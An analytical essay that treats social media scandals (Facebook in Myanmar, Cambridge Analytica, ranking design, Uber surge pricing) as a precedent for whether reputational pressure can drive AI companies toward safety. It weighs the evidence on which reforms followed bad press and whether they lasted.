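# Social media content-moderation scandals as a precedent for reputation-driven AI safety

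## How a public scandal could make a technology company safer

Between 2017 and 2021, Facebook and YouTube went through a series of public scandals. Hate speech against the Rohingya minority spread on Facebook in Myanmar while the army was driving the Rohingya out of the country. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused Facebook users' personal data. Large companies found their advertisements running beside extremist videos on YouTube. A former Facebook employee leaked the company's research on harm to its users. Each time, the company promised to do better. What the companies then changed, and whether the scandals were the reason, can help show how far fear of bad publicity can substitute for law in making a technology company safe. The same question now applies to AI firms, to the extent that their safety work depends on that fear.

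Reputation-driven safety is safety work that a company does because it would lose users, customers, advertisers, staff, investors or political goodwill if harm became public. It differs from work that the law requires and from work that managers would do anyway because they think it is right, though in practice the motives mix.

### Advertising, ranking and moderation

Facebook, Instagram and YouTube are free for most users, and their owners sell advertising shown to those users. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reported revenue of $201.0 billion for 2025, of which $196.2 billion came from advertising. Advertising revenue depends on how many advertisements people see and the price of each. In 2025 the number of advertisements rose by 12% and the average price by 9%, which compound to the 22% growth in Meta's revenue. The number rises when more people open the apps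 or stay longer, so Meta has a constant incentive to increase use. Engagement-maximizing design refers to the ranking goals and features (infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, like counts) that a company tunes to increase use.

Ranking does much of the work. A user's friends, groups and followed accounts can produce more posts in a day than the user will read, so software has to choose an order. Under engagement-based ranking the order follows the predicted chance that this user will click, watch, react, comment or share. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, and they describe the core of a typical system as a weighted sum. The software estimates a probability *p* for each action, multiplies it by a weight *w* that the company has chosen, and adds up the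 results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Real systems add hundreds of further terms, but the weights strongly influence which kinds of post rank highest. X, formerly Twitter, has published some of its weights, and *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) uses them to simulate the platform, with 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. If a user has a 20% chance of liking a post, a 5% chance of retweeting it and a 1% chance of replying, the post scores 0.285. Another post with a 5% chance of each scores 0.75 and ranks higher, although the user is much less likely to like it. Facebook used a formula of the same kind. A company's ranking objective is the quantity it builds its system to increase, such as watch time or a weighted sum like this one.

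Ranking posts by predicted engagement is profitable. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook and Instagram gave some users roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Many of the workshop's participants had also found that posts with high predicted engagement tended to score low on measures of quality. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, similarly observed in 2018 that people engage more with content as it nears the limit of what the rules allow, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. But ranking for quality can serve the company better in the long run. When Facebook switched off some of the quality terms in its ranking for a random group of users, they were slightly more active than other users after a month but less active after two years. Some safety work is therefore good business even without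 a scandal, and publicity matters most for harms that remain profitable in the long run.

Content moderation means setting and enforcing rules on what a platform's users may post. A platform can remove a post, label it, or demote it, which means placing it lower in the feed. It can also demonetize a video or channel, which cuts off the advertising income but leaves the material online. Demotion is both a form of moderation and a ranking decision. Meta says that when its systems predict that content is objectionable, it removes the content or ranks it lower. To apply its rules, a platform needs enforcement capacity, meaning reviewers, language skills and detection software.

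American law requires little content moderation, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives platforms broad immunity for what their users post. In *The New Governors*, a 2018 article based partly on interviews with people who built moderation systems, the legal scholar Kate Klonick names the threat to advertising revenue as the main reason platforms moderate. Some of her interviewees also spoke of corporate responsibility. Users are uncomfortable on a site that leaves everything up and spend less time there, but they post less and lose trust if it takes too much down. In November 2009, Facebook's moderators were still working from about one page of internal rules, which listed things to delete. One moderator recalled that the list included "Hitler and naked people". The detailed rulebook came later, and outside complaints shaped much of it.

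### What a scandal can cost

Users can respond to a scandal by leaving the platform. Many commentators blamed Twitter's stagnant growth in the mid-2010s on its failure to control harassment. The company tightened its abuse rules in 2015, after a campaign of threats against women in the games industry drew worldwide attention. Klonick takes this as partial support for the idea that platforms compete for users through their rules. But leaving means giving up contacts and history, and she points out that some unhappy users stay and press the company to change.

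Advertisers can leave more easily. Those on Facebook and Instagram have no long-term commitments, and many spend only a small part of their budgets there. They want brand safety, an assurance that their ads will not appear beside content that embarrasses them. *Empire and the megamachine*, which compares two controversies over social media content, argues that content rules emphasize brand safety because multinational advertisers are cautious.

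Staff can resign, protest or take documents to the press. In 2016 Facebook employees objected when the company left up statements by Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, that broke its rules on hate speech. Staff who are paid partly in shares also lose money if a scandal leads investors to expect any of the other losses, because the share price then falls. Meta's costs for 2025 included $20.4 billion of share-based pay.

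A scandal can make a company safer by giving legislators, regulators and courts evidence and public support for taking action. This is now the most visible route at Meta. Meta (2026) reported that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 rose by 26% to $64.6 billion while operating income fell by 37% to $13.0 billion. Gerut (2026) attributes the fall in profit to billions of dollars in settlements and soaring spending on AI. Because both reduced profit, the size of the fall doesn't show how much the lawsuits cost. The rise in revenue does show that advertisers as a group had not left.

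### The case for relying on reputation

The reputation-driven safety thesis holds that these costs are large enough, and managers foresee them well enough, to make a company prevent serious harm without a law that compels it. In rough terms, a company will fix a problem when

p × L > C

where *p* is the chance that the harm becomes public, *L* the loss that would follow, and *C* the cost of the fix, including any engagement that the company gives up. Journalists, researchers and whistleblowers raise *p*. Boycotts, resignations and lawsuits raise *L*. A company that has watched a rival suffer will revise both upwards before anything goes wrong at home.

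There are good reasons to think a public scandal could make a technology company safer. Platforms built their moderation systems even though the law would not have held them liable for most of the content they removed, which is hard to explain unless some other pressure was at work. Public anger can move a company in days, while a statute takes years and may be out of date when it passes. Public anger also crosses borders and does not depend on lawmakers understanding the product. Fear of bad headlines can lead a company to drop a feature before it causes a scandal. Such decisions leave little trace, so a count of scandals will tend to understate the effect of reputation.

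The inequality also shows a weakness in the thesis. A company can protect itself by lowering *p* through secrecy or *L* through good crisis management, without reducing the harm. The outcome also depends heavily on whose suffering makes *L* large.

### Shock, indignation and exception

*Public Platforms*, a 2016 paper by the media scholars Ananny and Gillespie, describes how such episodes usually run. A public shock is an incident that draws enough criticism to become widely visible, calls a platform's basic workings into question, and challenges its owners to behave differently. It may be a disaster in the outside world, an appalling piece of content, or an exposé of something users did not know about the system. Users or journalists voice indignation, and the wider press may take it up. Often the company apologizes and the matter ends there. If critics press hard enough, the company makes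 an exception to its normal business.

The main example is Uber, the ride-hailing company, whose software raises fares when demand exceeds the supply of cars. New York closed its subway on 29 October 2012 ahead of Hurricane Sandy, flooding kept many tunnels shut, and Uber's fares reportedly more than doubled in many cases. Users accused the company of profiteering. On 1 November Uber suspended the increase, promised drivers double their normal fee and gave up its own 20% cut. The offer ended a day later and reportedly cost the company $100,000. The state's attorney general opened an investigation. In July 2014 Uber agreed to cap its fares in emergencies below those of the three most expensive days of the previous two months, and it extended the cap to the whole United States.

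Uber had capped emergency fares in the United States but not abroad. In December 2014 a gunman took hostages in a Sydney shop, people fled the area, and Uber's software raised fares to as much as four times the usual level. Uber responded to the renewed outrage with free rides, refunds and an apology. Even in New York, when a blizzard approached, Uber said it would apply the cap only if the authorities declared a state of emergency.

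Ananny and Gillespie give several reasons, drawn from cases like this, to think that public outcry is a weak form of governance. It focuses on one company and one incident, when the same problem may be occurring elsewhere in a different form. The public's demands are often vague, and the outcry fades once the company responds or the press moves on. By releasing public anger, it may even make lasting intervention harder to achieve. Each user of a platform sees a personal feed, so outsiders cannot easily tell how common a problem is, and company secrecy makes complaints hard to verify. Companies also have many ways to manage anger, from charitable gifts to partnerships with respected organizations. A company that relies on software that learns can also present a failure as a stage in the product's improvement, as Google did when its photo software labelled Black people's faces as gorillas.

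Regulators who step in after a scandal often rely on voluntary agreements with no funding or clear penalties. Ananny and Gillespie suspect that Uber negotiated a cap that would rarely limit its fares. They object most to the exception itself, because a company can quietly undo it later and because it tends to legitimize the rule. For example, arguing that Uber should not raise fares in a hurricane implies that it may raise them on an ordinary Friday.

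This argument relies on chosen examples and includes the concession that some shocks led to real changes in design or policy. The Uber case could even support the thesis, since anger led the company to act within days and then brought in a public official, who obtained something more lasting. Finding out how often that happens would require counting cases.

### Do platforms change their rules after bad press?

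Marchal, Hoes and colleagues (2025) measured negative news coverage of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in *How Negative Media Coverage Impacts Platform Governance* (*Political Communication*). They collected news from 26 influential American and British outlets between January 2005 and January 2021. They kept the 19,560 articles that named one of the platforms in the headline and treated it as a company making decisions, and discarded those that mentioned it only as the place where something happened. A text classifier with 80% accuracy against human labels marked about a third of the remaining articles as negative. Facebook received most of the criticism, which grew noticeably after the Cambridge Analytica disclosures of 2018.

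To track what the companies did, the researchers used an archive of saved policy pages and found 252 substantial changes between 2007 and early 2021: 126 at Facebook, 90 at Twitter and 36 at YouTube. The count covers terms of service, privacy policies and community guidelines, except that it leaves out YouTube's community guidelines, which contain most of that site's rules on videos.

The analysis uses a recurrent-event survival model. Medical researchers use survival models to estimate how exposure to something, such as a workplace chemical, changes the chance of falling ill at a given moment. The recurrent-event version handles events that can happen more than once. Here the event is a policy change, and the exposure is the negative coverage accumulated since the last one. The count returns to zero after each change, on the assumption that the change has relieved the pressure. The model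 also adjusts for non-negative coverage, total coverage, news of regulatory action, and recent policy changes at rival platforms. The results are hazard ratios. A ratio of 1 means no association, and 1.06 means that each additional unit of exposure is associated with a 6% higher chance of a policy change at any given moment.

Marchal and colleagues found, as they expected, that more negative coverage was associated with more policy change (hazard ratio 1.06, p < 0.001). They also expected a company's financial results to affect this link, but found no significant evidence of that. Criticism of a platform's policies and strategy was associated with policy change too (hazard ratio 1.05, p < 0.01), but not more strongly than criticism in general, as they had predicted it would be. The link between negative coverage and policy change was strongest in the first three months after the previous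 policy change and lasted until about the 32nd week, after which the estimate turned negative and became much less certain.

News of regulatory action, one of the control variables, was associated with fewer policy changes (0.87), as were recent changes at rivals (0.68). The first result does not establish that regulators slow reform, because the variable counts newspaper articles about regulation rather than laws or fines, and it overlaps with the model's other measures of coverage.

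The main finding is good evidence that changes to written policies correlated with bad press at three companies over many years. The study is observational, and the researchers say it cannot establish cause. More important for the thesis, it counts any substantial rewording of a public document as a policy change, so a looser rule counts the same as a stricter one, and so does a privacy policy that lawyers rewrote for a new product. The study doesn't measure enforcement or ranking, so a platform could publish a new rule, hire nobody to apply it, leave its ranking weights unchanged, and still appear responsive in the data.

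The researchers checked whether policy changes affected negative coverage over the following one to four weeks and found no significant effect. At least in the short run, that fits poorly with the assumption that a new rule relieves the pressure on a company. They also warn that companies may respond less to bad press in "secondary markets", which they could not test with their American and British newspapers.

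### Kinds of reform, and how to judge them

Since a new rule and a new ranking system are such different things, it is worth separating the reforms that can follow a scandal.

| Kind of reform | What the company changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content rules | Its written policy on what users may post | A ban on a type of hate speech |
| Enforcement capacity | The people and software that apply the rules | More reviewers who read the local language |
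| Disclosure | What outsiders can find out | Regular figures on removals, or data for researchers |
| Legal and governance duties | Who outside management can oversee or compel it | A consent order |
| Product design | The ranking objective and the features that increase use | A lower weight on comments, or autoplay off by default |

A consent order is a binding settlement in which a company accepts duties that a regulator or court can enforce, usually without admitting wrongdoing.

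These reforms differ greatly in expense and visibility. A company can rewrite a content rule in an afternoon, and journalists can read the result. Reviewers cost money every year. Changing the ranking objective may reduce the time people spend on the product, and therefore the company's income, yet outsiders can barely see the change. If companies weigh the expense of a fix against the damage from exposure, scandals should produce many new rules but few design changes, a prediction that can be tested.

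Whether a scandal made a company safer depends on whether the company adopted each reform, whether the scandal caused it, and whether it lasted after press coverage faded and the company's leadership or the political climate changed. A company may announce a reform without launching it, or launch it in only some countries, as Uber's passengers in Sydney found. Timing alone is weak evidence that a scandal caused a reform, because a company may announce under pressure what it had already planned, or may be responding to a threatened law or a commercial interest that favors the same change. Internal documents and testimony from former staff are better evidence where they exist.

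The hardest question is whether the reform reduced harm. Companies publish counts of the posts they remove, but a rising count may mean better detection or more bad posts. Measuring a fall in harm requires data on what people saw and what happened to them afterwards, and the company usually holds most of that data.

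## Facebook in Myanmar

Marchal and colleagues could not test whether platforms respond to bad press from their smaller markets. Myanmar is the best-known case of such a market, and Facebook arrived there at almost the same time as the internet. In 2012 only 1.1% of the population was online, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). The government opened the telephone market to foreign companies the next year, the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2, and by 2016 nearly half the population had mobile subscriptions. Phone operators attracted customers by letting them use Facebook without data charges. By mid-2018 Facebook had 18 million active users in a country of about 50 million people. Many of them used no other site, and the government announced the president's resignation on Facebook.

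The operators started the free-data offers on their own initiative. But in May 2016 Facebook and the state-owned operator launched Free Basics, Facebook's own scheme for free access to a limited set of online services. In *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* (2022), Myanmar digital-rights activists say the company did not consult them about the risks.

### Five years of warnings

The activists date their first warning to November 2012, when one of them briefed Facebook policy executives at a conference in Baku. Violence in the western state of Rakhine had killed scores of people that year, and abuse of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority there, was spreading on the site. The company did not answer their follow-up emails. In November 2013 Aela Callan, an Australian filmmaker, raised the same concerns with Facebook's vice-president for communications and public policy in California. By then, a Buddhist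 nationalist group had set up a page called the "Kalar Beheading Gang", using a slur for Muslims. The vice-president put Callan in touch with a team that worked on bullying.

In July 2014 a false rumor that a Muslim man had raped a Buddhist woman spread on Facebook and elsewhere. Riots followed in Mandalay, two men died, and the government briefly blocked Facebook. By the end of that year the company had translated its tool for reporting posts into Burmese and had one reviewer who could read the language.

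Matt Schissler, a researcher, and David Madden, the founder of a technology hub in Yangon, each gave a talk at Facebook's headquarters in the spring of 2015. An employee asked Schissler whether a genocide against the Rohingya was possible, and he said yes. The activists say they repeatedly told the company that organized political groups were behind the abuse, while the company blamed users' poor digital literacy and failure to report enough posts.

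Local groups did much of the detection themselves. They sent dangerous posts to Facebook by email and chat, usually in the evening, when the staff in Australia who managed the Myanmar market were asleep. Facebook typically removed the copy they had sent and left duplicates up. In June 2017 the manager in charge told the groups to use the ordinary reporting tool as well, saying that reviewers dealt with those reports within six hours on average. The groups' own data later showed a median closer to 48 hours.

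### The violence of 2017 and the UN mission

On 25 August 2017 a Rohingya armed group attacked a military base and up to 30 security posts, killing 12 security personnel. Within hours the army began what the authorities called "clearance operations" against the whole Rohingya population of northern Rakhine. The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar reported to the UN Human Rights Council in 2018 that soldiers had shot villagers, burned people in their homes and committed gang rape on a massive scale. The mission considered an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative. Fires and other attacks wholly or partly destroyed at least 392 villages, and nearly 725,000 people had fled to Bangladesh by August 2018. The mission called for senior commanders to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide.

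The mission's findings on Facebook take up one paragraph of its report. The mission called the role of social media "significant" and described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hate, in a country where "for most users, Facebook is the Internet". It judged the company's response slow and ineffective, though better in the months before the report. It said that how far posts had led to violence still needed independent examination. It also regretted that Facebook could not supply figures on hate speech in Myanmar, which were needed to assess the company's response.

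The mission's longer volume of detailed findings, quoted in The Intercept's *Facebook Brushed Off the U.N. Five Separate Times Over Calls for Murder* (2018), describes its own attempt to get a post removed. The post called a human rights defender a "national traitor" for allegedly cooperating with the mission. Users shared it more than 1,000 times, and commenters called for his death. The mission reported the post four times, and each time Facebook replied that it broke no rule. The mission also emailed an official company address and got no answer. Facebook removed the post several weeks later, after the mission found a personal contact at the company, but at least 16 copies were still circulating months afterwards. The man received death threats during this period.

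The activists had been right that the abuse was organized. In March 2024 another UN body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which gathers evidence for prosecutions, published an analysis of 43 Facebook pages from July to December 2017. The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024) reported that the IIMM found clear evidence that the military secretly ran the pages as a network. The pages often posted identical material, sometimes within minutes of each other. Dawn (2024) quotes the investigators' finding that the campaign continued while soldiers were burning Rohingya villages.

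### What Facebook changed in 2018

In late August 2018 Facebook removed the accounts of twenty military individuals and organizations, including the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, who had posted at the height of the killing that Myanmar had "no Rohingya race". The Prindle Institute's *Facebook and the Rohingya Genocide* reports that propaganda from the twenty had reached 12 million users. Facebook also banned Ma Ba Tha, a Buddhist nationalist movement that had used the platform to build hundreds of local chapters and campaign for laws aimed at Muslims. Activists credit that ban with curbing the movement.

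Facebook's enforcement capacity also grew. The figures up to June 2018 come from Reuters, which interviewed former reviewers and saw messages from Facebook staff. The last figure is Facebook's own, from *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018).

| Date | Reviewers for Burmese content | Active users in Myanmar |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 Burmese speaker, in Dublin | – |
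| Early 2015 | 2 Burmese speakers | – |
| Later in 2015 | About 4 Burmese speakers, in Manila and Dublin | 7.3 million |
| 2017 | Never disclosed | – |
| April to June 2018 | 3 in Dublin and about 60 in Kuala Lumpur | 18 million |
| November 2018 | 99 native speakers of Myanmar languages | About 20 million |

The ratio went from one reviewer for every 1.8 million users in 2015 to one for every 200,000 three years later.

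Facebook changed its rules so that it could remove misinformation likely to contribute to imminent violence. It also worked on detection software, which had trouble with Burmese script. Most people in Myanmar typed in Zawgyi, an encoding that differs from Unicode, the international standard for representing text. Reuters found that Facebook's translation feature turned a call to kill every Muslim in Myanmar into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". Facebook said the feature was separate from its hate speech detection. The company stopped offering Zawgyi to new users and began work on converting text between Zawgyi and Unicode.

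Warofka, a product policy manager at Facebook, reported that the company acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018. It found 63% of them before any user reported them, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017. This improvement took some of the work off volunteers, but the percentage covers only the content Facebook acted on, so it could be high even if Facebook missed most hate speech. According to an estimate in an internal document from 2019, later leaked, Facebook acted on about 2% of the hate speech on the platform as a whole. In August 2018, during that third quarter, Reuters and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking Rohingya and other Muslims still online, some of them six years old.

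There is strong evidence that publicity caused these changes, since the same people had been giving Facebook much the same information in private since 2012. In March 2018 the chair of the UN mission publicly blamed social media. In April Zuckerberg credited Facebook's "systems" with stopping inflammatory messages the previous September, and local groups replied in an open letter that they had been the system. He apologized, and US senators questioned him about Myanmar the same month. The day after Reuters published its investigation, Facebook publicly admitted that it had been "too slow" (NDTV, *Facebook says it was too slow to fight hate speech in Myanmar*). It removed the generals' accounts on the day the mission's report came out (Opinio Juris, *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’*, 2018). The hiring had begun before either publication, so neither explains it alone, and given the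 senators' interest, fear of legislation may also have played a part.

Expense does not explain the delay. Reviewers in Kuala Lumpur earned $850 to $1,000 a month. At the higher rate, 99 reviewers would cost about $1.2 million a year in wages, before the contractor's fees, while Facebook's net income in 2017 was $15.9 billion. If managers weighed the cost of a fix against the likely damage from exposure, they must have put that damage close to zero. It is at least as likely that nobody senior made the comparison. The activists recall that the company also neglected fixes that cost almost nothing, such as changing a word in the reporting form.

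### The commissioned assessment

Facebook also paid for an outside review by BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a non-profit consultancy, which kept editorial control. Between May and September 2018, BSR visited Myanmar twice, consulted around 60 people there and interviewed Facebook staff. *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) recommended that Facebook adopt a human rights policy with formal oversight inside the company, interpret its rule on credible threats of violence more strictly, and assess other high-risk countries in the same way. It also called for regular enforcement figures for Myanmar, the preservation of removed posts as evidence, and a plan for the 2020 election.

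Facebook said the assessment found that it hadn't done enough before 2018 and was now taking the right corrective actions. Critics thought BSR had been too lenient. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the assessment "anodyne" compared with the UN mission's findings, and a column carried by TechYes (2018) objected that BSR had done little to examine Facebook's own impact. BSR's description of its task largely supports these criticisms. It said that the assessment was not an audit or a fact-finding mission, and that judging how completely or effectively Facebook had implemented its policies was outside its scope. The recommendation that came closest to addressing ranking was that Facebook should research how hate speech spreads in Myanmar and act on the results.

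Facebook followed some of the advice. It had a human rights policy by June 2021, when Opinio Juris published the company's account of it in *Facebook’s Answers to Questions about its Human Rights Policy* (2021). But the company did not keep publishing country figures. Meta's enforcement reports in 2026 gave only global totals, so outsiders can no longer make the comparison that Warofka made in 2018.

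### How the reforms held up

Min Aung Hlaing seized power in a coup in February 2021. Until then, Facebook had banned particular officers and several ethnic armed groups but let the military as an institution operate on the site. DFRLab's *Inauthentic anti-Rohingya Facebook assets in Myanmar removed* (2020) noted that human rights activists had criticized this approach. After the coup, Facebook banned the military and prohibited false claims of widespread fraud in the November 2020 election, claims the generals were using to justify their takeover. Global Witness' *Myanmar's military massacred civilians, Facebook's algorithm amplified pro-military misleading and violent content* describes pages that Facebook's own software recommended to users in the following weeks despite the new rules. One repeated the fraud claim, and another carried a death threat against protesters who damaged surveillance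 cameras.

Global Witness ran a more direct test in 2022 by submitting eight advertisements containing hate speech and calls to violence against the Rohingya. The Star's *'Kill more'* (2022) reported that Facebook approved all eight and that the group withdrew them before they could run. Eight advertisements are too few to estimate a failure rate, and Facebook reviews advertisements separately from ordinary posts. But advertisements should be easier to moderate, since the company sees each one before the public does. Missing all eight is a bad result after four years of investment in Burmese moderation.

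The most detailed check is Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026). Between August 2025 and July 2026, researchers collected 232 public Facebook posts that they judged serious enough for international law to permit or require restriction. More than half targeted the Rohingya. The researchers monitored each post for a month, during which 132 (57%) disappeared. They then reported the remaining 100 through ordinary accounts inside Myanmar. Facebook removed three, then 13 more on appeal, leaving 84 of the original 232 (36%) online.

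Many of the rejections arrived exactly 96 or 120 hours after the report, and most appeal rejections arrived after exactly 156 hours. Human Rights Myanmar suspects that some reports closed automatically at a deadline without review, though it can't rule out batch processing or other explanations.

The sample came from keyword searches, recommendations and referrals, so it does not represent all hate speech in the country. Users may have deleted some of the 132 posts themselves. The researchers also left out the most dangerous posts, which they reported immediately. Nobody ran the same test in 2017, so the size of any improvement is unknown, but it is hard to imagine a company with four Burmese speakers removing more than half of such posts within a month. The reporting system, however, looks much as the UN mission found it. Meta loosened its moderation worldwide in January 2025, before the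 test began, and Human Rights Myanmar could not establish whether that affected the results.

### Did ranking spread the incitement?

Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) argues that the main problem was Facebook's engagement-based ranking, which reviewers and bans don't address because they deal with posts one at a time. Inflammatory posts draw more reactions than most, so the ranking showed incitement against the Rohingya to people who might not otherwise have seen it. On this view, moderators were removing material that Facebook's own ranking was distributing, and no realistic number of moderators could have kept up.

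Amnesty gives an example from 2014, when activists started Panzagar ("flower speech"), a campaign against hate speech. Facebook issued stickers that users could post under hateful material in protest. One activist involved said that Facebook's software counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post, and so showed it to more people. A weighted sum of predicted reactions would have this effect, because a predicted comment raises a post's score whether the user is angry or pleased.

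For the rest, Amnesty relies mainly on leaked internal documents in which Facebook staff linked ranking and recommendations to hate speech and extremism. Those documents make the mechanism credible, but most of them concern the platform in general, and none measures what users in Myanmar saw in 2017. Later evidence also supports the mechanism. Established publishers of disinformation in Myanmar told the activists that more than 90% of their views in 2022 came from Facebook's recommendations rather than from followers or shares. Human Rights Myanmar tried to measure amplification in its own study but gave up after months, mainly because the platforms disclose too little.

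Amnesty asked Meta what it had done before 2017 to keep its ranking systems from amplifying hatred. Meta replied that it could not discuss that period because of litigation, but that its investments in Myanmar since then had been significant. In November 2018, Facebook said it would reduce the spread of graphic or dehumanizing material while reviewers checked it, and that it planned to do the same for "spammy or sensational" posts. The activists say such measures had some success. The measures demoted certain kinds of content in one country but did not change the ranking objective.

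### How much of the violence can Facebook explain?

The evidence that Facebook was negligent is much stronger than the evidence for how much violence Facebook caused. Emails, meetings and the company's own admissions show that it was warned and acted too late. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM) has shown that the army used the site for covert propaganda. There is also good evidence that particular people were harmed, such as the man whom the UN fact-finding mission could not get Facebook to protect.

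Claims about Facebook's role in the massacres themselves are harder to support. The mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, said social media had played a "determining role", the phrase most often quoted, when he presented interim findings in March 2018, TIME reported. The final report was more cautious. According to Lawfare's *Facebook's Role in the Genocide in Myanmar*, the mission had no doubt that hate speech significantly raised tension and made people more receptive to incitement. But that finding covers hate speech from every source, including newspapers, sermons and officials.

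Some evidence suggests that the army would have attacked without Facebook. The mission found that commanders had planned the operations and had flown in soldiers from two infantry divisions weeks before the attacks that supposedly provoked the operations. In 2012, when about one person in a hundred was online, violence displaced more than 140,000 people, mostly Rohingya. New America's *How Much Is Facebook Really to Blame for Ethnic Cleansing in Myanmar?* adds that hostility to the Rohingya was already a mainstream view that the authorities promoted, not a fringe idea that Facebook had made popular.

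That does not clear Facebook, which could have made the attacks easier to carry out or more popular without being the reason for them. In *Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation*, written nine years after his talk at Facebook's headquarters, Schissler (2024) argued that most analyses look at too narrow a range of posts because they count only posts attacking the Rohingya. Scholars of genocide also study in-group policing, meaning pressure on members of the majority to support the violence or keep quiet about it. The post about the "national traitor" fits that description. If Schissler is right, counts of anti-Rohingya hate speech leave out part of Facebook's contribution, and a moderation system built around such speech will miss it too. The size of that contribution remains unknown, largely because Facebook holds the data on who saw which posts.

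### Evidence and compensation

Facebook preserved material from the accounts it removed in 2018, and in August 2020 it said it had begun giving data to the IIMM, which can pass evidence to courts. The Gambia brought a case against Myanmar under the Genocide Convention in 2019, and the International Court of Justice ruled in July 2022 that the case could proceed. Proceedings there and at the International Criminal Court were still under way in 2026. They concern the conduct of Myanmar and its military, and Facebook is not a defendant.

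In December 2021, Rohingya refugees began legal action against Meta, Facebook's owner, in the United States and the United Kingdom, claiming $150 billion. Plaintiffs in the United States have to overcome Facebook's immunity under Section 230. In September 2022, Amnesty counted at least three active cases seeking redress. Refugee groups in the camps at Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh also asked Meta directly for $1 million to fund an education project, but Meta refused.

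## Cambridge Analytica and Facebook's data rules

The Cambridge Analytica scandal concerned voters in the United States, where Facebook had its headquarters, most valuable users and main regulators, whereas the warnings about Myanmar came from a small market that earned the company little money. If fear of bad publicity can discipline a company at all, it should have done so in this case. On 17 March 2018 the *Observer* and the *New York Times* reported that Cambridge Analytica, which had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge.

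### From a quiz to 87 million people

Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, collected the data with an app called thisisyourdigitallife, which included a personality quiz. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, later seized Cambridge Analytica's computers and used their contents to reconstruct what had happened. Its final letter to Parliament, ICO (2020), describes how the scheme operated.

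A person who took the quiz authorized the app to read their Facebook profile, including the pages they had liked. Facebook also let the app collect data about that person's friends, who had never seen the quiz, unless the friends had blocked this in their privacy settings. Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, wrote that millions of Americans had restricted their information to friends without knowing that apps could still collect it. Chopra was then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. About 300,000 people used Kogan's app, and Facebook estimated that it gathered data on up to 87 million people, or roughly 290 for every user.

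The quiz-takers were valuable mainly as training data. Kogan had both their quiz answers and their likes, so he could build a model that estimated personality from likes and then apply it to friends who had not taken the quiz. In June 2014 his company agreed to sell the results to SCL Elections, Cambridge Analytica's parent. The two companies matched about 30 million people to American voter records by name, date of birth and location. Cambridge Analytica then added predicted scores for partisanship and for topics such as gay rights and the National Rifle Association, and used them to find groups of similar voters whom a campaign could target with advertisements.

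Kogan broke Facebook's terms by selling the data, but he did not hack Facebook to get it. Facebook offered developers in general access to the profiles of their app users' friends.

### What the profiles could do

Cambridge Analytica advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. The ICO thought this was probably an exaggeration. An inventory from 2015 listed 3,000 data points on 100 million people from one commercial supplier, but only about 50 on each of the 160 million people in the voter files. Staff used ordinary methods, downloading free, widely used software and trying different models until one predicted well. The models had some success with people whose data they were trained on, but the ICO judged that they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some staff privately doubted what their managers were telling the public.

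The ICO suspected that the 2016 US presidential campaign had used some of Kogan's data, but could not establish which data went into which campaign. It ruled out any use in Britain's 2016 EU referendum, because the data Kogan sold covered American voters. Byline Times (2020) complained that newspapers had misreported the ICO's letter, which was limited in scope, as clearing everyone of wrongdoing. The letter does record careless security, plans to move data offshore to escape the regulator, and a seven-year ban on the firm's head, Alexander Nix, serving as a company director.

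There is therefore little support for the claim that made the scandal famous, that psychological profiling had helped swing an election. The better-established harm is that tens of millions of people lost control of their personal data. The profiling claim probably caused more of the public anger than the loss of data did, which is a difficulty for any approach to safety that relies on public anger to identify the worst problems.

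### When Facebook closed the permission

The chronology comes mainly from the ICO and Chopra.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011–2012 | The FTC charges Facebook with deceiving users, partly about how much data apps could reach, and the two settle |
| April 2014 | Facebook announces that apps will lose access to friends' data, but gives existing apps a year's grace |
| May 2014 | Facebook refuses Kogan's request for longer access and leaves his app running for the grace period |
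| June 2014 | Kogan's company signs its contract with SCL Elections |
| May 2015 | The grace period ends |
| December 2015 | The *Guardian* reports that Cambridge Analytica is using Facebook data for Ted Cruz's presidential campaign |
| April 2017 | Nix certifies to Facebook that his company has deleted the data |
| March 2018 | The scandal breaks |

The main fix, ending most apps' access to friends' data, came almost three years before the scandal, so the scandal cannot have caused it. The FTC's complaint may have contributed, since it charged that apps could reach nearly all of a user's personal data, but Facebook kept friends' data available to apps for two more years after settling. According to internal documents that Chopra cites, apps that spent enough on advertising could go on collecting excessive data, while those that spent less would lose access.

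The grace period caused much of the damage. Kogan's company signed its contract after Facebook had announced the closure and refused him an extension, so an immediate cutoff would probably have prevented the sale.

Publicity and the investigation that followed exposed some exceptions. Certain favored developers kept collecting friends' data well into 2018. Facebook's general counsel disclosed in *FTC Agreement Brings Rigorous New Standards for Protecting Your Privacy* (Stretch, 2019) that the company had found other partners with continuing access to user data that month, while responding to the FTC.

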